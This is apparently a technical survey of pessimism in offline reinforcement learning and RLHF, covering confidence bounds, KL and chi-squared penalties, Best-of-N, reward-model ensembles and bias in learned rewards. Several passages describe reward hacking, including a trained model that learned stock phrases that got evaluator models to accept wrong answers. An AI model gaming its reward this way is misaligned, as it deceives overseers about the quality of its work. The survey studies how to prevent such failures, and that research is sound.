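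Ren and Xie first consider datasets in which each course has one overall score between 0 and H. Their algorithm estimates rewards for individual visits from these totals and evaluates policies pessimistically. Under realizability and completeness assumptions, its loss is of order H²√(C*/n), ignoring logarithms, and a lower bound has the same dependence on H and n when C* is at most 2. Reaching a given loss therefore takes on the order of H⁴ courses. When every visit has its own score, the corresponding lower bound is on the order of H³ courses.

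The extra factor of H arises even with two actions, one state per visit and no uncertainty about what happens next. Noise in the total can be of order H, so the data determine each visit's effect only to within about H/√n. Mistakes of that size at H visits add up to H²/√n.

For comparisons, Ren and Xie replace the regression on totals with the Bradley–Terry likelihood and keep the same leading dependence on H, n and C*, up to constants that depend on the choice model. Those constants may be very large. If totals can differ by as much as 20, then M is 20 and κ in Zhan and colleagues' bound is about 485 million. Ren and Xie's rate treats the choice model as fixed, so it doesn't show that a small number of comparisons is enough when courses are long.

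The clinic could reduce the range by asking doctors to compare two treatments at a single visit, judging each by how the patient would do with the best care afterwards. The relevant range then covers only differences in Q* at one visit and can be much smaller. But as with the methods that estimate only Q*, a confidence set for Q* doesn't provide lower bounds on the values of other policies. Zhan and colleagues' method for this case picks the treatment with the highest estimate, without pessimism. Its guarantee requires broader coverage of treatments and a limit on how often the best treatment is nearly tied with another.

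These results also rely on rewards that add up over visits. Ren and Xie prove that if a course counts as a success only when every visit goes right, the number of trajectories needed can grow as 2^H, even with C* at most 2. For 20 visits, getting the expected loss below 1/8 takes more than 262,000 scored trajectories in the worst case. Almost all recorded courses fail, and a failure gives little information about which visit went wrong.

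### What the confidence level assumes

Suppose the class G of reward functions is finite and the recorded choices follow the true reward r*. For any candidate r in G, the ratio of the choices' probability under r to their probability under r* has an average of 1, so it exceeds |G|/δ with probability at most δ/|G|. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's log-likelihood exceeds that of r* by more than log(|G|/δ). A tolerance of ζ = log(|G|/δ) therefore gives a set that contains r* with probability at least 1 − δ.

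With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, ζ is 16.8. If M = 2, one comparison changes the log-likelihood gap between two candidates by at most 2, so excluding any candidate takes at least nine comparisons. A single surprising choice therefore has little effect on the pessimistic rule.

The average is 1 only if the doctors choose with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to r*, including how consistently they prefer the better reply. The candidates must also include r*. In the linear case, the features must therefore capture everything that affects the doctors' choices. Zhu and colleagues treat the features as fixed, whereas OpenAI also adjusted them while fitting the reward for InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback.

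The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the individual choices, which requires the choices to be independent once the pairs are given. A doctor who ranks nine replies produces 36 pairs from a single ranking, and treating those pairs as independent would make the confidence set too small. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting rankings into pairs still gives a usable estimate, but n in their bound is the number of rankings. In large samples, using the likelihood of the full ranking gives a more precise estimate than splitting it into pairs.

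Finally, all the doctors must share one reward function. The formula contains no term for who made the choice, so it treats every disagreement between two doctors as chance. If these conditions hold, δ means the same as it does for data with scores. But r* is the reward behind the doctors' choices, which need not measure the patients' health.

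## Penalties on distance from a reference policy

The pessimistic methods for comparison data need the worst plausible reward function for every policy, which is too much computation for a language model. Developers usually restrict the policy instead. They start from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model before reinforcement learning, whose replies the reviewers compared. They then choose the policy with the largest

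Ĵ(π) − β·D(π, π_ref),

where Ĵ(π) is the average learned reward of π's replies, D measures the distance between the policies, and β is the price of that distance. The aim is to prevent overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the learned reward while the replies get worse. A reward function fitted to the reference policy's replies can be badly wrong about replies that this policy almost never gives.

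### Two measures of distance

For a single question, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergences are

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

χ²(π, π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(a) (π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1)²,

where the sums run over replies. With many questions, both are averaged over the questions.

Suppose the clinic's reference policy gives a standard reply 99% of the time and names a diagnosis 1% of the time. The table shows the distance from this policy to a new one that names a diagnosis more often.

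| New share of replies naming a diagnosis | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 12.1 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 49.5 |

Let w be the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a). KL is the average of log w over the new policy's replies, while chi-squared is half the average of w, minus ½. The two are close for small changes, but a reply that becomes a thousand times more likely adds far more to chi-squared than to KL.

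The difference matters when the learned reward is wrong about a rare reply. Suppose a reply has a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model rates it one point above all the others, although it is no better. With β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(r̂(a)/β), where r̂ is the learned reward. This policy gives the overrated reply 99.8% of the time, compared with 0.002% under the chi-squared penalty.

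### From a distance to a lower bound

The chi-squared divergence also limits how much a reward error can grow when the policy changes. Let τ be the root mean square error of r̂ on the reference policy's replies, and define an average coverage coefficient

C̄^π = Σ π(a)²/π_ref(a) = 1 + 2χ²(π, π_ref).

This is the average of w under π, so it never exceeds the largest ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

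|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ Σ [π(a)/√π_ref(a)] · [√π_ref(a) |r̂(a) − r(a)|] ≤ τ√C̄^π.

The quantity Ĵ(π) − τ√C̄^π is therefore a lower bound on the true value of every policy. Since τ√C̄^π is at most βC̄^π/2 + τ²/(2β) for any β > 0, so is

Ĵ(π) − βC̄^π/2 − τ²/(2β).

The last term is the same for all policies, so maximising this bound is the same as maximising Ĵ(π) − β·χ²(π, π_ref). The chi-squared penalty is thus a form of pessimism, with β controlling its width. (The constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each question doesn't affect this choice.)

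The same steps as in the LCB proof show that the chosen policy π̂ satisfies, for any comparator π,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ τ√C̄^π + βC̄^π/2 + τ²/(2β).

Setting β = τ/√C̄^π gives a bound of 2τ√C̄^π. As with LCB, only the comparator's coverage matters. But τ combines the errors of all replies into one number. If each of A replies has its own estimate, with an error of about L divided by the square root of its number of records, the bound is about √A times LCB's.

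### Changing one line of DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned this idea into a training method by modifying Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies

r(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + a constant for each question s.

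Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each recorded choice in terms of the policy, so developers can fit the policy directly. The new method, χPO, replaces log w with w + log w, which corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The chi-squared term provides the pessimism, and the KL term keeps every probability above zero, as the substitution requires. χPO also clips the implied reward differences.

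The guarantee for χPO has the same three terms as the bound above, up to constants. If the candidate policies include the best one under the combined penalty, τ is of order V·e^(2R)·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n). Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| the number of candidate policies, R the largest reward and V a limit on the implied reward differences. The factor e^(2R) loosens the guarantee when the reward range is wide, as κ does in Zhu and colleagues' bound.

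Huang and colleagues use a small example to show why the KL penalty alone can fail. Half the time, the reference policy gives a standard reply, which scores 0.5. Two rare replies each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and one scores 1 and the other 0. All remaining replies score 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare reply appears in the data. The reward model then has no evidence about which rare reply is good and may rank them the wrong way round. The table gives the loss in that case, relative to always sending the standard reply, for a KL penalty and a pure chi-squared penalty.

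| β | Loss with KL | Loss with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| 0.145 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

For β up to 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072 here, the KL loss stays above a constant however large n is. A KL coefficient near 1/log n does reasonably well in this example, with a loss of about 1/√n, but Huang and colleagues say that a more elaborate construction makes the KL penalty fail for every β.

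In their experiment, they trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarise posts. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

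At their best settings, the methods differ by 0.7 points, which is within the standard errors, but χPO suffers much less from a poor choice of β or too much training. Part of this robustness comes from a stronger penalty at the same β, since χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL. Its win rate at β = 0.05 still fell by eight points between the second and fourth passes.

### Pessimism when sampling replies

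Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use the learned reward to choose among its replies. The usual method, Best-of-N, draws N replies and returns the one with the highest learned reward. A larger N makes the draw more likely to include a good reply, but also more likely to include one that the learned reward overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off when the learned reward has root mean square error τ.

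Suppose τ = 0.01 and N = 10,000. A reply with probability 1/10,000 can be overrated by a full point without exceeding τ, and Best-of-N has a 63% chance of drawing it. In general, the loss can be of order τ√N, ignoring logarithms. Even with the best N, the loss can be of order τ^(2/3) when coverage is good. No method can guarantee a loss below ¼τ√C̄ once C̄ is at least 16. For τ = 0.001 and constant coverage, these two rates give 0.01 and 0.001, apart from constants. Best-of-N achieves a linear rate in τ if the comparator's largest ratio w is bounded and N is tuned to it.

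Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, which is

π(a) = π_ref(a)·max(0, (r̂(a) − λ)/β),

with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm estimates λ from N replies. It then goes through replies from the reference policy, accepts each with a probability proportional to π(a)/π_ref(a), and returns the first one it accepts. Ignoring logarithms, this takes about R/β draws, where R is the largest reward. Sampling from the KL-penalised policy in the same way can take e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is 20 draws against 485 million.

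With β = τ/√C̄, the loss is of order τ√C̄, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, because β limits the departure from the reference policy regardless of N.

The experiments used maths and science questions with known answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Best-of-N with 8,192 replies and the smallest reward model lowered the accuracy of the model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%. InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, with a standard error of about the same size. Across three tasks and four reward models, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in eight of twelve cases, but many differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but did not tune N for Best-of-N. They suggest that the gap is small because answers are either right or wrong.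 The average and the largest coverage ratio of the best policy are then equal, and Best-of-N can do well in that case.

### When the objective includes the KL term

So far, the penalty has been a way to get a higher true reward. Another group of theorems treats it as part of the goal and measures loss by

J_β(π) = J(π) − β·KL(π, π_ref).

Estimation errors cause smaller losses under this objective than under reward alone. If π* is its maximiser, the loss of any policy π is exactly β·KL(π, π*). For the policy that maximises the estimated objective, this is roughly quadratic in the reward error. Suppose the reference policy gives two replies equally often and β = 1. The first reply is better by 0.1, but the reward model's estimate for it is 0.1 lower than for the second. Always choosing the reply with the higher estimate loses 0.1 in reward, whereas maximising the estimated J_β loses only 0.005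 in J_β. If both differences are halved, the reward loss halves and the loss in J_β falls to a quarter. With errors of order 1/√n, the loss in J_β can therefore fall as 1/n.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves this rate with coverage of π* alone. Its algorithm, KL-PCB, subtracts a confidence penalty from each reward estimate and then computes the best policy under the KL penalty. Without the confidence penalty, the loss is at most (1/β) times the mean square reward error under some policy between π̂ and π*, and the data may cover that policy poorly. When the confidence penalty makes every estimate too low, moving from π* towards π̂ takes probability away from the replies with the largest errors. The mean square error under the intermediate policy is then at most the error under π*, so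 the data need to cover only π*.

For finite sets of S questions and A replies, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determine the rate up to logarithms. With C* as the largest ratio of π* to the reference policy, it is

SAC*/(βn) if β is at least about √(SAC*/n),

√(SAC*/n) if β is smaller.

The factor A arises because many replies can be nearly optimal at once. If A replies are equally common and half are optimal, C* is only about 2, but each reply has about n/A records. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) also uses pessimism to obtain the 1/n rate, but with the two policies in the opposite order in the KL divergence.

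Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the confidence penalty is unnecessary for the 1/n rate. Their greedy rule fits the reward by maximum likelihood and chooses the policy that would maximize J_β if the fit were exact. When rewards are between 0 and 1, the KL term ensures that every policy that could be optimal for J_β gives each reply between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. This provides the coverage that the greedy rule normally lacks, so a reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's replies can't be arbitrarily inaccurate under any of these policies.

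The cost is a constant that grows exponentially in 1/β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the theorem requires

n ≥ (6/β)·e^(2/β+1)·C_ref·log(|G|/δ)/ε

comparisons for a loss of ε, where C_ref measures how well the data cover the reference policy and |G| is the number of candidate reward functions. The factor in front of C_ref is about 120 for β = 1, 1.8 million for β = 0.2 and 8 × 10¹⁹ for β = 0.05. KL-PCB's requirement grows only as 1/β, apart from its coverage factor.

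This exponential growth reflects a real weakness of the greedy policy, not just of the proof. In the earlier example with β = 0.05, the reward model was wrong about one reply in a million, and the greedy policy gave that reply almost every time. Its loss in J_β is 0.69, although the reward model's mean squared error is only 0.000001. Wu and colleagues didn't test this range in their experiments. They used β = 1 and six actions in an online setting, where the greedy rule did slightly worse than optimistic ones.

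Their theorem also covers preferences that no single reward function can explain, such as doctors preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal is then a policy that no other policy beats. Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that without a KL term in the goal, no method can guarantee a small loss, however large n is, even if the data cover such a policy with a ratio of at most 2. The KL term avoids this problem by keeping the target and its opponents close to the reference policy.

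With a chi-squared term in the objective, the greedy rule doesn't need coverage of π*, and the number of records it needs has no exponential constant. Zhao and colleagues prove that this number grows only as 1/(βε), apart from the complexity of the reward class. In their simulations, coverage affected the loss under the KL objective but hardly mattered under chi-squared once there was enough data. The greedy rule for the chi-squared objective is the same rule that served as pessimism for the true reward. The objective still depends on coverage through the penalty it subtracts.

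A fast rate for J_β is therefore not a fast rate for patients. In the example with two replies and β = 1, even the exact maximiser of J_β gives the worse reply 47.5% of the time. For any comparator π, the loss in true reward satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂)] + β·KL(π, π_ref).

If the best reply has a reference probability of 1/C, the last term can be as large as β log C. Shrinking it requires a smaller β, which raises the estimation term SAC*/(βn). Balancing the two terms makes the loss fall as 1/√n again. The faster rate is useful to a clinic that values staying close to the reference policy for its own sake, for instance because doctors have already approved that policy's style.

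### Setting the coefficient

For true reward, the chi-squared coefficient β should be about τ/√C̄. Since τ shrinks as 1/√n, quadrupling the data should halve β. LCB's penalties shrink automatically as the counts grow, but keeping β fixed at 0.05 makes the learned policy too cautious as the data accumulate.

The best β also depends on how well the data cover a policy the developer has not yet found. The table shows the bound derived above for τ = 0.01 and a comparator with C̄ = 100 when the developer sets β for a different value of C̄.

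| Value of C̄ assumed | β | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.605 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.200 |
| 400 | 0.0005 | 0.225 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.605 |

An error of a factor of four in either direction raises the bound by only an eighth, while a factor of 100 triples it. When nothing is known about coverage, the 2024 paper recommends β proportional to 1/√n, which gives a loss of order C̄/√n instead of √(C̄/n). The paper also proves that some β achieves the better rate for all comparators at once, but says it is unclear how to find it from the data.

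A different penalty would remove the need to guess C̄. Maximising Ĵ(π) − τ√C̄^π, the lower bound from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, gives a loss of at most 2τ√C̄^π for every comparator, by the three-line proof. The developer can calculate or estimate C̄^π for any proposed policy, because both policies are known. This penalty follows from the derivation above and is not a method from these papers. But because of the square root, the best policy for one question depends on the policy for the others.

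That rule still needs τ, which compares the learned reward with a true reward that nobody observes. The theorems bound τ with probability 1 − δ, so the confidence level affects β. The bound also depends on the size of the policy class and e^(2R), and its constants are too loose to give a usable number. KL-PCB doesn't need C* to compute its confidence penalties, but it takes β as given by the objective, so a developer who wants high true reward must still choose β. In practice, developers try several values and compare the results, as both papers by Huang and colleagues did with an outside judge or known answers.

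Distance penalties can also be cautious where caution isn't needed. In Zhu and colleagues' example with four replies, a confidence bound could select the best reply even though nobody had judged it. If the reference policy never gives that reply, both divergences are infinite for any policy that does, so no choice of β makes it available. Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper acknowledges that some earlier methods have guarantees based on tighter measures of coverage, which reflect the structure of the reward or policy class, and that its own techniques seem unable to provide such guarantees.

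## When a confidence level does not cover the error in a learned reward

A confidence bound on a reward estimate accounts for sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of records and shrinks as records accumulate. It does not account for bias, the gap between the value the estimate converges to and the reward the clinic intends. Suppose the doctors who compare draft replies tend to prefer confident ones, correct or not. More comparisons then measure that preference more precisely but don't remove it from the estimate. Bias also arises if no function in the reward class can distinguish a correct reply from a fluent one, or if the doctors judge how helpful a reply sounds while the clinic cares about patients' health a month later. The theorems for comparison data assume that the class contains the right function, and they treat any mistake the doctors share as part of the true reward.

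### The bias of the chosen treatment

With unlimited data, the estimate for treatment a converges to some value m(a). Let s(a) = m(a) − r(a) be its bias, and let e(a) be the size of the bias without its sign. The confidence intervals cover m(a) instead of r(a), so the three-line proof for LCB now gives m(a*) − m(â) ≤ 2b(a*). Rewriting this in terms of true rewards gives

r(a*) − r(â) ≤ 2b(a*) + s(â) − s(a*)

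≤ 2b(a*) + e(a*) + e(â).

This result is a direct extension of the proof, not a published theorem. LCB has an advantage over the greedy rule because its guarantee does not depend on b(â), the uncertainty about the chosen treatment, but the guarantee does depend on that treatment's bias. The first line also shows that a bias common to all treatments is harmless, since only the difference between their biases matters.

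Here is a clinic with 10,000 records of each of two treatments.

| Treatment | Estimate | True value | Lower bound, δ = 0.05 | Lower bound, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.572 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.672 |

LCB selects B and loses 0.10. Equal counts give equal penalties, so no confidence level changes this choice. δ would have to be about 10⁻³⁴⁷ for B's interval to reach down to B's true value, and LCB would still select B.

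More data can make the choice worse. If B had only 100 records and the same average, LCB at δ = 0.05 would correctly prescribe A. Once B has 167 records, LCB switches to B and never switches back. With fewer records, the penalty protected the clinic from the biased estimate only because the estimate was also imprecise, and LCB would have rejected B even if B's true value had been 0.70.

Choosing the highest score also favours options whose bias is upward. Suppose K replies are equally good and their biases are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The top-scoring reply then has an average bias of 0.15 for K = 10 and 0.32 for K = 1,000, even with unlimited data on each reply. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove an upper limit of √(2v log K) on this bias for a broader class of errors, where v plays the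 role of the variance. The limit grows slowly with K, and training the reward model on more comparisons does not reduce it.

The records would look the same if B's true value were 0.70, so no other rule can solve the problem from them. As with the clinic that had no records of one treatment, every rule does badly in one of the two cases, here with an expected loss of at least 0.05. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a similar comparison of two worlds to prove a lower bound for learners that can ask only a limited number of informative questions. The bound depends on how common the misjudged cases are and how large the bias is. The obstacle disappears if a calibration oracle lets the learner direct its questions to those cases.

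### Disagreement as a substitute for a confidence bound

A neural network supplies no count N(a) from which to build a penalty. Instead, developers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and lower a reply's reward when the models' scores differ. If the errors of five models were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, the lowest of the five scores would exceed the true reward with probability 1/32, so for a single reply the minimum would be a lower confidence bound at about the 97% level. But if all five models overrate the reply, the minimum is also too high.

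Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first study of this method for language models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on the labels. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, trained on identical data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They compared three rewards: the average of the five scores, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance.

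When Best-of-N chose among up to 12,500 replies, the ensembles improved the true score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to overoptimization, while the two pessimistic rewards did not. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rewards reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

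This is good evidence that ensembles handle sampling error, but weaker evidence that they handle bias. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random changes a reply's probability of winning a comparison from p to 0.25 + 0.5p, which is above one half exactly when p is. The better reply still wins more often, so more data would reveal which one it is. The small models may have been unable to represent the large model's judgements, which would be a source of bias. But the large model's score was the intended reward by definition, so the experiment had no gap between what the labeller rewarded and what the researchers wanted.

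### Five models, one mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used mostly human judgements in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each task. With 25 reward models per task and size, they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

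The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 replies, they gave the highest score to different replies more than half of the time. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model behaves once a policy has searched for replies that the reward model scores highly.

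Separate pretraining made the ensembles more useful. With the largest reward models and Best-of-N, a larger reward model preferred the selected summaries to those of the initial policy at these rates:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining | 90% |

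Subtracting a penalty for disagreement helped little. The plain average usually performed best or nearly best, although the more cautious rules did slightly better for smaller models on the summarisation task. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the others, so it could have the same errors. Evaluation with a general language model that had not been trained on those data showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning.

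Some failures affected every member of an ensemble of reward models. After training against the ensemble, models trained to be helpful answered in lists roughly half the time, although about 8% of the replies in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length, except those trained for factual accuracy, which became short and dropped numbers, leaving less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so the failures could not be detected from disagreement between members.

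Several models can make the same error far from their data. Suppose reviewers slightly prefer longer summaries, but extra length stops helping after 50 characters, which is beyond most of the data. Five models each learn that reward rises with length, with an average slope of 0.010 per extra character and a standard deviation of 0.001 between models. At x extra characters, the average score has risen by 0.010x and the models differ by about 0.001x. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 0.008x, so the penalised reward still rises without limit. Subtracting λ times the variance instead stops the rise at 5,000/λ extra characters, which is 10,000 for λ = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues used with Best-of-N.

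Four times as much data of the same kind would halve the spread between the slopes, so the variance penalty would allow 40,000 extra characters even though the trend doesn't continue. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but can underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. They add that analytic confidence sets, such as those of Zhu and colleagues, cover only the uncertainty from a finite number of comparisons.

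Afrin and Shihab separate the two parts of an ensemble's error. Let each of J models have an error c + uⱼ, where c is shared and the uⱼ are independent of it and of one another, with equal variances. Then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J)·Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the scores within the ensemble. The shared error appears only in the first line. The next table gives square roots of these quantities for two ensembles of five.

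| Standard deviation of shared error | Standard deviation of each model's own error | Typical disagreement | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The first ensemble's estimated uncertainty is a quarter of the second's, but its error is more than twice as large. Adding members would reduce the second ensemble's error but hardly change the first's.

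The error that all the models share can't be determined from their scores. Adding any function h of the replies to the true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves every score unchanged, along with any penalty computed from the scores. Afrin and Shihab conclude that identifying the shared error requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

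Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and each rule picked one answer per problem. The variance-penalised reward picked a correct answer for 13 problems and the plain average for 12. No rule, including taking the minimum of the five rewards, did clearly better than the average. The test could detect only large differences, since just 3% of the answers were correct and most problems had no correct answer among the 32. Averaging all five models beat using one by about three percentage points.

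Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on maths problems without using the answers. They asked four language models whether each solution was correct and used the average log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. One evaluator was the model in training, and the other three belonged to different model families. Accuracy improved at first, but with enough training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the model learned stock phrases asserting that its answer was the only logical conclusion, and most of the evaluators accepted them. The reward included no penalty for disagreement, but such a penalty would be small where evaluators agree on a wrong answer.

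Rentschler and Roberts got better results by showing the evaluator the true answers to some problems in runs where the model judged its own solutions. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and fell only slightly when they did it for 1%.

Other methods and settings have produced more favourable results. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking than standard algorithms, using a discount based on disagreement between value estimates and between human annotators. The tests used small decision problems and simulated robots, not language models, and disagreement between annotators can't reveal a mistake they all make. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic. On the Reddit summaries,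 they trained a good policy far from the original data without a distance penalty.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a reasoning model close to its reference policy during offline training, a form of caution, can increase reward hacking when the model later trains online. The minimax theorems do not cover this later training because their setting ends once a policy is chosen.

Some recent methods do supply a coverage guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval by checking predictions against held-out examples. Standard conformal prediction guarantees that a chosen share of intervals will contain the recorded label for new examples drawn in the same way as the held-out ones. The guarantee does not cover replies from a policy in training, because they are drawn differently. Also, if reviewers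 overrate B, an interval that contains their label can exclude B's true value.

The size of a disagreement penalty is usually not a confidence level at all. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the average, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. Given a distribution of plausible rewards r for a reply, its pessimistic reward is

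−β log E[e^(−r/β)].

The adjusted reward approaches the average as β grows and the lowest plausible reward as β goes to zero. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, though they note that the two can differ. With σ = 0.2, the uncertainty penalty σ²/(2β) is 0.2 for β = 0.1 and 1.0 for β = 0.02. Neither number corresponds to a probability of error. The derivation also assumes that σ measures the real uncertainty. If the models agree on an error, σ is near zero, and so is the penalty for any practical β.

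### Bias that is largest where data are scarce

Pessimism can still reduce the harm from bias if the worst errors are on rarely seen options. Suppose each treatment's bias is at most c/√N(a), for a single constant c. Then a penalty of (L + c)/√N(a) covers both bias and sampling error, and by the three-line proof, LCB loses at most 2(L + c)/√N(a*). The clinic has to know c to set this penalty. In the example with 10,000 records of each treatment, B's bias of 0.20 requires c = 20, compared with L = 1.48 for δ = 0.05. Even this wider penalty would be equal for both treatments, so it would not change their ranking.

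Distance penalties depend on a similar assumption. The chi-squared penalty's guarantee, 2τ√C̄, remains valid under bias if the reward model's error τ includes the bias. But then τ stops shrinking as comparisons accumulate, and the coefficient β = τ/√C̄ must stop shrinking too. With a bias of 0.05 in τ, the guarantee can't fall below 0.2 for a comparator with C̄ = 4. For C̄ = 100 it can't fall below 1, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The developer can't determine from the comparisons whether 0.05 is the right figure.

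The lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found were rare in the data, so a penalty on distance from the data would have discouraged them. But a mild preference for length was already present among ordinary summaries, where there were many comparisons and a confidence bound would have been narrow.

### Adding an allowance for error

An analyst who assumes that no bias exceeds ζ can enlarge every interval by ζ. The intervals then cover the true rewards, and LCB loses at most 2b(a*) + 2ζ. LCB's choice doesn't change, because every score falls by the same ζ. In the example, ζ = 0.20 lowers the two bounds from 0.585 and 0.685 to 0.385 and 0.485, and LCB still selects B. The reported bound is now valid, since B's true value of 0.50 is above it. A hospital with a safe alternative that scores 0.50 would see that B isn't guaranteed to be an improvement and could keep the alternative.

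The allowance changes the choice only if it is more than 0.10 larger for B than for A. If the clinic knew that reviewers were reliable about A but might be off by 0.20 about B, the scores would be 0.585 for A and 0.485 for B, and LCB would correctly prescribe A. The records contain nothing that would justify this difference in allowances.

In problems with several visits, a small allowance for error can add a large term to the bound. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021) enlarges its confidence sets by an assumed error ζ in the function class. This adds a term of order √(H⁵·d·ζ) to one of its bounds, where H is the number of visits and d measures the complexity of the class. The term does not shrink as the learner collects more data. With H = 20, d = 1 and ζ = 0.01, it is about 179, ignoring constants, while the total reward is at most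 20 if each visit's reward is at most 1. The paper concerns online learning, but the offline bounds of Xie and colleagues also allow for imperfect function classes in the threshold that defines the confidence set.

### Sets for unmeasured confounding

Researchers have worked out the required sets in most detail for unmeasured confounding, in which an unrecorded fact influences both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors who gave B mainly to patients who were already recovering created this kind of bias. The usual tool is the marginal sensitivity model, which *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies to MDPs. The model limits how much the odds that a patient receives a treatment can differ between those given all the relevant facts and those given only the recorded ones. The ratio of the first to the second must lie between 1/Γ and Γ,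 where Γ = 1 means there is no confounding.

Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 90% of patients and treatment B to 10%, every score is 0 or 1, and the average score is 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B. We find the lowest mean that B could have by giving its failures as much extra weight as Γ permits and its successes correspondingly less. The table shows the result with unlimited data, so none of the reduction comes from sampling error.

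| Γ | Lowest possible mean of A | Lowest possible mean of B | Pessimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| 1.2 | 0.592 | 0.646 | B |
| 1.5 | 0.580 | 0.565 | A |
| 2 | 0.570 | 0.430 | A |

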